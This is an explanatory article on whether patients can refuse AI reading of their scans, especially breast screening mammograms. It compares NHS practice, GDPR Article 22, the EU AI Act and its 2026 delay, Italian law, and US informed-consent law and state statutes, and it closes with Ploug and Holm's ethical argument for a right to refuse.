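A woman's right to refuse AI is clearer in EDITH than in ordinary NHS care. Under NHS England's guidance on screening data, *National population screening programmes* (updated June 2026), a person can accept or decline screening, stop the invitations, keep her information out of research and stay off national disease registers. The guidance doesn't mention AI or offer any choice about how staff read the images.

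It is unclear whether patients can refuse to have AI read their chest X-rays and other hospital scans. More than half of British radiology departments use AI to interpret images, and the National Data Opt-out does not cover that use, because it is part of the patient's own care. The National Data Guardian explains that patients are understood to agree to ordinary uses of their records when they seek treatment. For example, a specialist doesn't ask permission before opening the file of a patient referred by a GP. A hospital could argue that AI reading is also an ordinary use. A patient who disagrees would have to ask the radiology department, which may not have a way to keep her scan out of the software.

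### If AI replaced the second reader for good

Because EDITH's centres still use double reading for a third of their clinics, they can offer two human readers to women who refuse AI. If AI became the second reader everywhere, having two human readers would no longer be the normal procedure. The change is meant to save staff. In *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, the British government wrote that one specialist could do what now takes two, and that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. The Capital Region of Denmark has already used AI to send about 70% of its screening mammograms to a single reader, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

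Keeping a human-only route would take little of the readers' time. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so replacing the second reader with AI would save up to 2.1 million readings. If 0.5% of women refused, human readers would still have to do about 10,500 of those readings. Even if 5.5% refused, the same percentage as have registered for the National Data Opt-out, the service would keep more than 94% of the saving.

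Services will also need human second readers for other reasons. The GEMINI software did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they met its exclusion criteria. Another 4,992 women's images never reached it because of a computer fault. In EDITH, two humans read any mammogram that the AI can't handle, such as those of some women with breast implants. A permanent service could do the same for women who refuse AI. This argument will weaken if later programs can read almost every mammogram, since a centre might then have no regular work for a second human reader.

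A service could also honour a refusal more cheaply by giving the woman one human reader and no AI. Her scan would be checked less than British women's scans are today, and many women would reasonably see that as a penalty for refusing. Or the service could offer no alternative, so that she could avoid AI only by declining screening.

The NHS will change its procedure only if EDITH shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method, Zhang reports. Proposals to use AI in the programme also go to the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening. The committee's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* requires each proposal to include a flowchart of how people move through screening. The committee could ask for a branch showing what happens to women who refuse AI. The NHS would then have to decide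 how to screen these women before it gave up routine double reading.

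## European law: human oversight and the right to refuse an automated decision

Women in the EDITH trial can refuse AI because the researchers included an opt-out. European Union law gives patients a narrower right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects people from certain fully automated decisions. The AI Act, a newer law, regulates the software and the hospitals that use it. Neither law gives patients the right to refuse all use of AI on their scans.

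### Article 22, step by step

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit scores, usually called SCHUFA. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the article applies only if three conditions are all met:

1. There is a decision. The Court gave this word a broad meaning, which can include a calculated probability.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health.
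3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. It therefore applies even if the patient does not object. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the patient, EU or national law authorises it, or the patient has explicitly consented.

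An automated decision that uses health data must also have either the person's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. Hospitals normally process health data under a different part of the GDPR, which covers diagnosis and care and satisfies neither requirement. A hospital therefore can't justify an AI-only diagnosis just by pointing out that it is treating the patient.

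Whichever exception applies, the patient must be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The hospital must also tell the patient that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences.

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the patient has a real choice, so a hospital that relies on consent needs another way to read the scans of patients who refuse. This is the closest EU law comes to a right to refuse diagnostic AI. If national law, rather than consent, authorises the automated decision, the patient may only be able to ask for human review afterwards.

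### A scan that only the AI reads

If a screening service adopted the partly automatic system that researchers tested in Spain, a woman whose mammogram got a low score from the software would receive an all-clear without any human looking at the images.

The first two conditions are clearly met. The third probably is too, although the service could argue that an all-clear changes nothing for the woman. An all-clear ends the search for cancer until her next screening, and if it is wrong, her treatment may start much later. Article 22 therefore probably applies, and the service would need her explicit consent or a law that authorises the system.

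However, the right to human intervention is of little use to a woman with a false all-clear because, unlike someone refused a loan, she doesn't know she has a reason to ask for a review. The prohibition protects her better, because a data protection authority can enforce it without a complaint from her.

### A radiologist who reads with AI

When a radiologist examines the images, considers the software's marks and then decides, the decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR gives the patient no right to refuse the AI. Most diagnostic AI is now used this way.

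A patient may have a weaker right under Article 21 of the GDPR. If a public hospital processes her data to carry out a task in the public interest, she can object for reasons related to her own situation. The hospital must then stop processing it unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. It might well argue that safe and timely diagnosis is such a ground.

Since leaving the EU, Britain has replaced Article 22 with its own rules. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. For decisions that use health data, the British law's chapter *Rights of the data subject* keeps similar limits: the person must explicitly consent, or there must be both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. These limits should not affect EDITH as long as the human who looks at each image really assesses it.

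### A radiologist who almost always accepts the score

A third patient's radiologist opens every scan but almost always accepts the AI's score. Officially a human decides, as in SCHUFA.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

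The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor. Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore didn't take the score outside Article 22.

On the day of the Schufa ruling, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the ruling also covers many AI systems that prepare decisions for people. In the regulator's view, the person who decides must have the expertise and time to scrutinise the AI's suggestion and, if necessary, override it. A radiologist's cursory look at the images would therefore not be enough to keep the decision outside Article 22. But this is one regional regulator's opinion, and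 its medical example was choosing patients for a study, not diagnosis.

It is uncertain whether the ruling applies to diagnosis, partly because the Court's reasoning depended on three parties being involved. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A hospital usually both runs the software and makes the diagnosis, so the patient can hold one organisation responsible for both. But a hospital that buys its software may understand it no better than the bank understood the score.

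A radiologist has the images as well as the AI's result, whereas a bank may have little besides the credit score. The sepsis alert is therefore closer to SCHUFA than an AI reading of a mammogram is, although a nurse can still examine the patient before acting on the alert.

It is also hard to say what "almost always" means in screening. Suppose the software and a radiologist each recall 4% of women, and both choose them at random. They will still agree about 92% of the time:

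(0.96 × 0.96) + (0.04 × 0.04) = 0.923

A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove that the radiologist relies on the software. Cases where the radiologist's own reading differs from the AI's are more informative. In the Milan experiment, radiologists moved from a correct reading towards the AI's wrong one in about a third of cases. That influence is strong, but much weaker than that of a score that settles almost every loan application.

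A patient could hardly collect such evidence herself, but she may not need to, because the GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to show that it complies. A hospital would have much more evidence of compliance if it recorded each radiologist's reading before and after the AI's output appears than if it kept only the final report.

So the third patient has a plausible argument but not a clear right. Even if she won, the hospital might not have to stop using AI. It could instead give its radiologists enough time to check the software properly, which would take the decision outside Article 22, because the article protects her only from decisions made without real human judgment.

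### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Of the products it allows on the market, "high-risk" systems face the strictest rules. Most diagnostic AI falls into this category because of how the EU regulates medical devices.

The Medical Devices Regulation covers software that reads scans, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation covers software that analyses blood or tissue samples. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk products need approval from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has designated. As Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains, the AI Act lists both regulations in Section A of its Annex I. An AI program that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval.

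Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A radiologist must be able to understand the program's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the program. The manufacturer must also enable the radiologist to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Awareness of the AI's pitfalls may not help much. In the small experiment with training videos, radiologists tended to follow the AI even after watching a video about them. Article 14 sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice, and it doesn't expressly require manufacturers to test how clinicians respond to it. The technical standards that could fill this gap are late.

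Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A hospital must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any data it feeds into the system are suitable
- monitor the system and report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

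Six months would be too short a time to keep logs for breast screening, because an interval cancer can appear two years or more after a normal result. A hospital that had deleted its logs by then could not use them to check what the software had shown the radiologist.

Gitau points out that the Act requires traceability and monitoring but doesn't settle who is responsible when a clinician accepts a wrong result. It could be the clinician, the developer or the hospital.

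### Being told about the AI and getting an explanation

Two provisions of the AI Act seem especially relevant to patients. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Articles 26(11) and 86 of the EU AI Act cover only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, so Article 26(11) doesn't require a hospital to tell a woman that AI helped to read her mammogram, and she can't demand an explanation under Article 86.

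Annex III covers some health uses, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, setting health insurance prices, and triaging patients in an emergency. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that a program can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. A sepsis score that decides whom an emergency department sees first might qualify as both, but the same score running in the background on a ward probably would not. The table shows how the rules apply to a program that reads scans.

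| Rule | Does it cover the program? | What it does for the patient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the decision is solely automated | Prohibits the decision without consent or legal authority, and gives a right to human intervention | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Requires a design that clinicians can oversee | August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26, general duties | Yes | Requires the hospital to provide trained oversight, monitoring and logs | August 2, 2028 |
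| AI Act, Article 26(11) | No, unless the use is in Annex III | Requires the deployer to tell people about the AI | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, unless the use is in Annex III | Gives a right to an explanation | Little practical effect before December 2, 2027 |

Hannah van Kolfschooten, a legal scholar at the University of Basel, argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *How can radiology protect patients' rights in era of AI?* that the GDPR and the device rules don't protect patients adequately, and that the AI Act is too general to protect them adequately either. Van Kolfschooten proposes a European charter of digital patients' rights, professional guidelines for radiology and better training.

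### The 2026 delay and the fight over medical devices

The table shows the new dates for the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

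According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26 and the test for what counts as high-risk. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it probably has little to apply to until that test takes effect. Programs on sale before the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so patients may see the effects even later.

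The Omnibus also changed some of the rules themselves:

- Hospitals no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They must take measures to support its development, a weaker duty.
- An AI component counts as a "safety component" only if its manufacturer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A program that speeds up a scanner's workflow may therefore no longer be high-risk, but software that is itself a medical device doesn't depend on this definition.
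- The European Commission may limit duties under the AI Act where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) considers the high-risk rules excessive and criticises the Omnibus for delaying them without fixing them. In March 2026 the Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful duties. The final deal, reached on May 7, left them in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses the industry's disappointment, since manufacturers had wanted a single procedure under the device regulations.

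The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics and amend Annex I of the AI Act. Notified bodies would then assess AI devices entirely under device law, according to Medical Device Network. The Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of German testing organisations objects to taking medical devices out of the AI Act in this way.

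Patients would lose no right to be told or to get an explanation, because Articles 26(11) and 86 don't cover most medical devices. They could lose the indirect protection of Article 14 and the hospital's duties under Article 26. Lawmakers could copy Article 14's design requirements into device law fairly easily, but the hospital's duties would fit less well because the device regulations mainly bind manufacturers.

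According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the reform would also relax the risk classes of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. Even if devices stay in Section A, a program that moved into a class needing no notified body would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

### Italy: a right to be told

National law can give patients protections that the AI Act leaves out. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 10, 2025, allows AI in prevention, diagnosis and treatment but leaves the final decision to doctors, according to Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). Read literally, this would bar AI from giving a patient the all-clear unless a doctor has checked the result. The law also gives patients a right to know when AI is used in their care and forbids using AI to discriminate in access to healthcare, according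 to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on artificial intelligence*.

An Italian woman therefore has a right to know that AI helped to read her mammogram, which EU law alone usually doesn't give her. But the strength of this right is unclear. pharmaphorum's *What US healthcare companies and medical researchers need to know* notes that the Italian law contains a statement that it creates no new obligations, but also describes the rules as directly affecting medical practice. A hospital might cite that statement to argue that a general notice in the waiting room is enough. The law called for decrees and guidance by October 2026, which could settle such details.

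Law 132 gives patients no right to refuse the AI. A separate Italian law from 2017 lets adults refuse any diagnostic test, in whole or in part. A woman could certainly use it to refuse the mammogram. She might also argue that the AI's reading is a part of the test that she can refuse separately, but the hospital could reply that her right to refuse a test doesn't extend to how doctors read it.

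## American law and hospital consent forms

An American patient who wants to know whether AI reads her scans, or wants to prevent it, has to rely mainly on state law. State courts decide what doctors must tell patients before treatment, and a few legislatures have added rules about AI. Beyond that, her options depend on what her hospital or clinic will agree to.

### What a doctor must tell a patient

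In February 1959 a Washington surgeon, William Spence, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. Spence had not told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Canterbury sued. Spence testified that warning patients of the risk was not good medical practice, because it might put them off surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled against Canterbury without letting the jury decide.

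In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial and held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors can't limit this duty to what their colleagues usually tell patients. They need not list every remote danger, and may stay silent in an emergency or if the information itself would seriously harm the patient.

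*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states are split roughly evenly between the reasonable-patient standard and an older one based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

Neither standard fits the reading of a scan very well. The D.C. Circuit tied the duty to a patient's decision about whether to have a treatment. A woman decides whether to have a mammogram, but nobody asks her to approve how a radiologist reads it. Cohen notes that courts typically treat a patient who accepts treatment as having agreed to its many small parts. One court held, for example, that a doctor needed no separate consent to use forceps during a delivery. Some states also limit informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude the reading of a mammogram.

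Patients may not even know how qualified the person reading their scan is. In a lawsuit described by Radiology Today, a radiologist at a small hospital had judged a spinal scan normal. The patient's lawyer asked whether the radiologist had told the patient that no specialist in nervous system scans was available. The radiologist did not believe he had a duty to consult one about a scan he considered normal.

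### A journal article or another doctor?

Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, looks for older cases that resemble a doctor's use of AI. If AI is just another source that a doctor consults, like a journal article or a half-remembered lecture, courts are unlikely to require doctors to disclose it. Doctors don't tell patients everything that informed a recommendation, and most patients would find it odd if they did.

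The answer may change if AI is more like another doctor. In a New Jersey case, a patient said he had asked for a particular surgeon, but two of the surgeon's colleagues operated instead. The state's supreme court held that he could sue. Oklahoma's supreme court held that a surgeon needs the patient's consent before letting someone who is not a doctor perform significant parts of an operation. Both cases concerned surgery, and Cohen is unsure how far they extend to diagnosis. The comparison gets stronger as doctors adopt the AI's conclusions more automatically.

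Patients can rely less on cases about inexperience, because most courts do not require doctors to volunteer that they lack experience. California's supreme court requires doctors to disclose financial and research interests that may affect their judgment. A hospital that adopts AI purely to save money might have such a conflict of interest, but one that adopts it to improve care does not.

Cohen concludes that existing law generally does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI. A patient would have a more plausible claim, though still not an easy one, if:

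- she asked about AI and the doctor misled her
- the AI largely made the decision
- the hospital's reasons for using the AI conflicted with her interests
- the doctor had no good reason to believe that the AI was reliable.

A doctor can have good reason to trust a treatment without knowing how it works, as with aspirin. A regulator's approval can be such a reason. FDA clearance is a weaker reason to trust detection software, because few companies test how clinicians respond to their programs.

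A hospital might also have its own duty to obtain informed consent. In a Utah case, a hospital let staff use a ventilator that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed while staff were moving a badly injured child, who died soon afterwards. An appeals court held that a hospital should obtain informed consent when it authorises the use of unfamiliar equipment. Few courts seem to have followed this ruling, but a patient could cite it against a hospital that installed AI without testing it locally.

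In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (*Michigan Law Review*, 2026), Rodriguez argues for a broader duty to disclose AI use. Rodriguez imagines a patient whose trusted doctor reports a clear MRI scan without mentioning that an algorithm ruled out cancer. Under the proposed rule, doctors would have to acknowledge AI once it goes from a background tool to a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but they would not have to explain how it works. The rule expressly does not give patients a veto over AI or a right to a human-only reading.

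Cohen and Rodriguez disagree less than they appear to. Cohen mainly predicts how courts would apply existing cases. Rodriguez argues that AI judgment is material under *Canterbury*, but accepts that current law would not have required anyone to tell the patient in the MRI example about the AI.

They differ mainly on whether AI is more like a source, such as a journal article, or a colleague. The experiments with wrong advice give Rodriguez some support. An AI that leaves a tumour unmarked on a woman's mammogram can lead a radiologist to dismiss it, whereas a journal article doesn't contain a judgment about her scan. But a human colleague's wrong advice can also mislead a doctor, and radiologists don't normally tell patients when they ask someone in the next room for an opinion. Rodriguez replies that courts already consider it relevant who makes the decision when trainees take part or a hospital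 sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

The proposed threshold would be hard to apply. Software that marks a tumour has clearly contributed to the diagnosis, but if it marks nothing and the radiologist clears the scan, the radiologist may not know whether the missing mark made a difference. A hospital would probably find it simplest to notify every patient that AI might have been involved, without saying whether it influenced her result.

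Some patients have a particular reason to want to know whether their doctor is relying on AI. If a program learned mostly from images of white women, it may work less well for Black women. Bridges (2024), in *Race in the Machine*, argues that doctors should disclose their reliance on AI that probably reflects racial inequities. Cohen sees a possible role for such disclosure but thinks consent is no substitute for fixing the software.

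### What a patient would have to prove

Even if a court accepted that a doctor should have disclosed the AI, the patient would still have to show under *Canterbury* that the undisclosed risk came about and harmed her, and that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have refused. Evidence like the MASAI trial would help the doctor, because if screening with AI finds more cancers overall, a prudent woman who knew about the AI might well have accepted it.

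She would also need evidence that the AI contributed to the harm. The Nottingham experiment gives a rough idea of her chances in the most favourable case, a cancer that the software failed to mark. Readers found 71% of such cancers alone and 39% with the software, so they missed 61% with it. At least 32 percentage points of that 61% were cancers they would have found alone:

(0.71 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) = 0.32 ÷ 0.61 = 0.52

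In an American civil case, the patient usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. At 52%, she would only just succeed on this point. The experiment was small, so a court might give these figures little weight. She could make the argument only if someone had kept a record of what the software displayed.

### Disclosure laws in Texas and California

Texas has two laws that require health care providers to disclose their use of AI. One of them, *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within their licence and review the records the AI creates. They "must disclose the practitioner's use of that technology to the practitioner's patients".

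The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out that the law does not specify how to disclose AI use. The law also sets no deadline, so a hospital could argue that a line in its registration paperwork is enough. How the duty works in radiology is unclear too, because the radiologist who uses the AI may never meet the patient, and the doctor who gives her the result may not know that AI was involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a deliberate one. The law does not give patients a right to refuse the use of AI.

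The other law, H.B. 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider who uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" must disclose it by the day the service begins, except in an emergency. But the provider must disclose that the person "is interacting with" an AI system, and a woman whose mammogram goes through detection software never interacts with it.

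The Texas Medical Association reads H.B. 149 as covering patients who interact with AI. The American Medical Association describes it more broadly, as requiring disclosure whenever a provider uses AI in a health care service. The difference matters less for scans because S.B. 1188 separately requires doctors to disclose diagnostic AI. Patients can't sue under H.B. 149, but they can complain to the attorney general, who must give the provider 60 days to correct a violation before going to court.

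California's AB 3030 covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information. The California Legislature's *AB 2575* summarises the law as requiring the clinic to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. AB 3030 doesn't require the clinic to mention software that marks a mammogram, because the marks are not a message to the patient.

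According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1979, the 2026 bill specified that a licensed professional must exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on the output of decision-support software. Such a rule might discourage doctors from accepting AI results without checking them, but it would be hard to enforce because a report doesn't show how carefully the radiologist checked.

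### Hawaii and Colorado: two opt-outs that patients never got

The Hawaii Legislature's *SB 2281* (2026) came closer to a right to refuse. It would have required a provider to send a patient written notice before using AI as a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision about her. As first introduced, the bill counted any decision with a significant effect on the patient's health as consequential. The notice had to let her opt out of having her data used for profiling that contributed to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Profiling included automated processing to evaluate a person's health, so the opt-out could well have covered AI that reads a scan.

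The Hawaiian bill's language resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but its opt-out was not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. A patient could have used it even if a radiologist made the final decision. She could also have appealed afterwards and, where technically feasible, had a human review the case. The bill passed its second reading in the state senate in February 2026 but later failed.

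According to Holland & Knight, Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given people the right to appeal certain AI-assisted decisions and to opt out of some profiling, including in decisions to provide or deny health care. It was unclear whether reading a scan counted as such a decision. Lawmakers replaced the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the new version exempts FDA-regulated medical devices and most of what health care providers do, so it offers patients little protection from diagnostic AI.

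| Measure | Status | Must a provider say that AI helped to read a scan? | Can the patient refuse the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas S.B. 1188 | In force | Yes | No right in the law |
| Texas H.B. 149 | In force | Unclear | No right in the law |
| California AB 3030 | In force | No, it covers only AI-written messages | No right in the law |
| Hawaii SB 2281 | Failed | Yes, if the AI was a substantial factor in the decision | Probably, through the opt-out from profiling |
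| Colorado's 2024 law | Replaced before it took effect | Unclear | Unclear |

Other new state laws give patients a say over AI or guarantee that a human takes part, but they don't cover diagnosis. Manatt Health lists three laws from 2026, in Maine, Rhode Island and Colorado, that require a patient's consent to certain uses of AI in therapy, mostly when software records or transcribes a session. Four states passed laws that year to stop insurers from denying coverage on the basis of AI alone. A patient in those four states may therefore have a clearer right to have a human decide whether her scan is covered than to have a human interpret it.

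### What a consent form would need to say

Without a legal right to refuse, patients depend more on the hospital's own forms and procedures. MedPro Group's *Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent* advises hospitals to develop consent processes for AI over time, drawing on experience, new regulations and court cases. A hospital that follows this advice has to decide whether its form only informs patients or also gives them a choice.

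A hypothetical consent form might say, "We may use software, including artificial intelligence, to help read your images." A patient who signs it has been told about AI, but not whether she can refuse it. If she crosses the sentence out, the receptionist may have no way to act on it. For her to refuse in practice, the form would need a second sentence, such as "If you do not want this, tell the technologist before your scan", and the hospital would need a procedure for honoring her refusal.

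The hospital would also need to decide what refusing the AI means. A radiologist could hide the software's marks, but the AI would still have processed the images, and its score might already have changed their place in the worklist. To keep the AI from processing the images, someone would have to stop the system from sending them to it. The technologist who takes the images may be the last person who can do this in time.

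According to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, patients and clinicians usually cannot opt out of sepsis alerts. It adds that a hospital that tells patients about such a system still has a duty to make sure the system is accurate. Otherwise, hospitals could use a notice as an easy substitute for testing.

### AI note-taking and paid mammogram AI

Patients can refuse AI much more easily when it takes notes. *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* (Ruppelt, Anthony and Farmer, 2026) reports that nearly a third of American physician practices use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft a summary. Doctors commonly ask for spoken permission before switching the scribe on, and will probably type the notes instead if the patient says no. A patient can also ask the doctor to pause it while discussing something sensitive.

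Refusing AI note-taking is simple because the patient is in the room and the doctor controls the program and can immediately take notes another way. Doctors also have a legal reason to ask permission, because state laws on recording conversations sometimes require it. None of this helps a patient whose scan goes to a radiologist she never meets. But doctors evidently can accommodate patients who refuse AI, even though the software saves them time.

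Some breast imaging practices charge patients for AI, a practice three radiologists discuss on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026). When AI is a paid extra, the patient has to choose it, and she can decline by not paying. All three worry that charging will leave poorer women without access. One of them, Amy Patel of Liberty Hospital in Missouri, disagrees with charging patients cash for it.

Paid AI programs also weaken the argument that refusal is impractical. If a practice can keep its software off the mammograms of women who don't pay, it can presumably do the same for women who object. But a woman who declines the paid program would still have to ask whether any AI is involved, because the practice may use other software on everyone.

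### Should hospitals keep the AI's output?

The radiologists on Hall's podcast disagree about whether to save the AI's marks and recommendations in a hospital's scan archive. Manisha Bahl's practice at Massachusetts General Hospital decided not to save them for one ultrasound program. The program analyzes only the current images, so it may recommend a biopsy of a lump that Bahl knows has not changed for a year. Bahl says that if the practice saved every output, radiologists would have to explain each disagreement in their reports, and the conflicting advice might confuse patients.

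Patel's practice saves the output of its ultrasound program and uses it to audit the software. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh also favours keeping records, partly for legal reasons. Developers update these programs often, so rerunning an old scan a year later may give a different result. Without the original output, nobody can prove which result the radiologist saw.

A hospital that deletes the AI's output will also find it much harder to investigate whether clinicians defer to it. The strongest argument for deletion is the burden on radiologists, but a hospital could reduce that burden by asking them for a short reason, such as "unchanged for a year", only when they overrule a high score.

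### How fear of a lawsuit could increase deference

Saving the software's output could also change how radiologists read scans. If the software marks a spot, the radiologist dismisses it and it turns out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the scan with the tumour marked. A needless recall is much less likely to end in court, so a radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to follow the software's alarms even when they seem wrong.

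A simple model shows how this works. Let *p* be the radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer, *M* the cost to the radiologist of missing one, and *R* the cost of a needless recall. A radiologist who minimises expected cost will recall the woman if:

p × M > (1 − p) × R

If a radiologist considers missing a cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall, they will recall women whose estimated chance of cancer is above about 2%. If the legal risk from a saved AI mark makes a miss twice as bad for the radiologist, the threshold falls to about 1%, and a spot with an estimated 1.5% chance now leads to a recall. If those estimates are accurate, recalling 1,000 women with such spots would find 15 cancers and cause 985 false alarms. Only 1.5% of these recalls would be correct, compared with 15% in the invented screening round described earlier.

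The numbers are invented, but the model shows how this pressure differs from automation bias, because the radiologist's opinion of the spot has not changed. Neither training people to recognise automation bias nor having them read the images first would therefore fix it.

The effect on all-clears is less obvious. A radiologist who suspects cancer still has a strong legal reason to recall the woman, even if the software marked nothing. But when the radiologist is unsure, a saved all-clear from the software may feel like protection, because the defence can argue that the software also missed the tumour. That could make a second look seem less necessary on the scans where the software's misses do the most harm.

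New laws could make radiologists more or less likely to defer to AI. Manatt Health counts about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools in the first half of 2026, none of which had passed by midyear. One would have extended malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI, giving radiologists a legal reason to question the software as well as to follow it. Another would have stopped AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overruled their product. That might ease the pressure on radiologists if it moved some of the cost of mistakes to the companies, but a radiologist could still be sued for ignoring a correct alarm.

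## The argument for a right to refuse AI diagnosis

Neither American nor European law gives patients a general right to keep AI out of their diagnosis. In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have one. Ploug is a philosopher at Aalborg University in Denmark, and Holm is a doctor and philosopher at the universities of Manchester and Oslo. They later came to think that a different right would protect patients from harm more effectively, as they explain in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023).

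### The 2020 argument

Ploug and Holm gave three reasons for a right to refuse. Doctors help patients work out what they want and act on it, AI can be biased and hard to understand, and patients may have rational concerns about what medical AI will do to society.

The argument about what patients want applies better to treatment than to diagnosis. One patient may want to live as long as possible, while another cares more about how she feels from day to day, and a doctor can adapt the treatment accordingly. Holm (2024) points out in *AI in medicine* that AI advice is usually based on one fixed ranking of a patient's interests. The threshold in mammography software similarly sets a balance between missed cancers and false alarms, but a radiologist has a threshold too, and doesn't ask each woman which she fears more.

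Bias is a weaker reason to single out AI, because doctors are also biased. Ploug and Holm reply that teamwork, training and the threat of lawsuits restrain doctors' biases. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), Hatherley doubts that these restraints work well and argues that many of them also apply to AI.

The argument from concerns about society is the most distinctive of the three. It has four premises:

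1. People have a right to act on rational concerns about the future of their society.
2. A concern is rational if the person can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people.
3. Some concerns about medical AI pass this test. Ploug and Holm's examples are that AI may outmatch doctors, that a monopoly may come to control AI diagnosis, and that AI may take control of key institutions.
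4. A patient who can't refuse AI can't act on these concerns in her own care.

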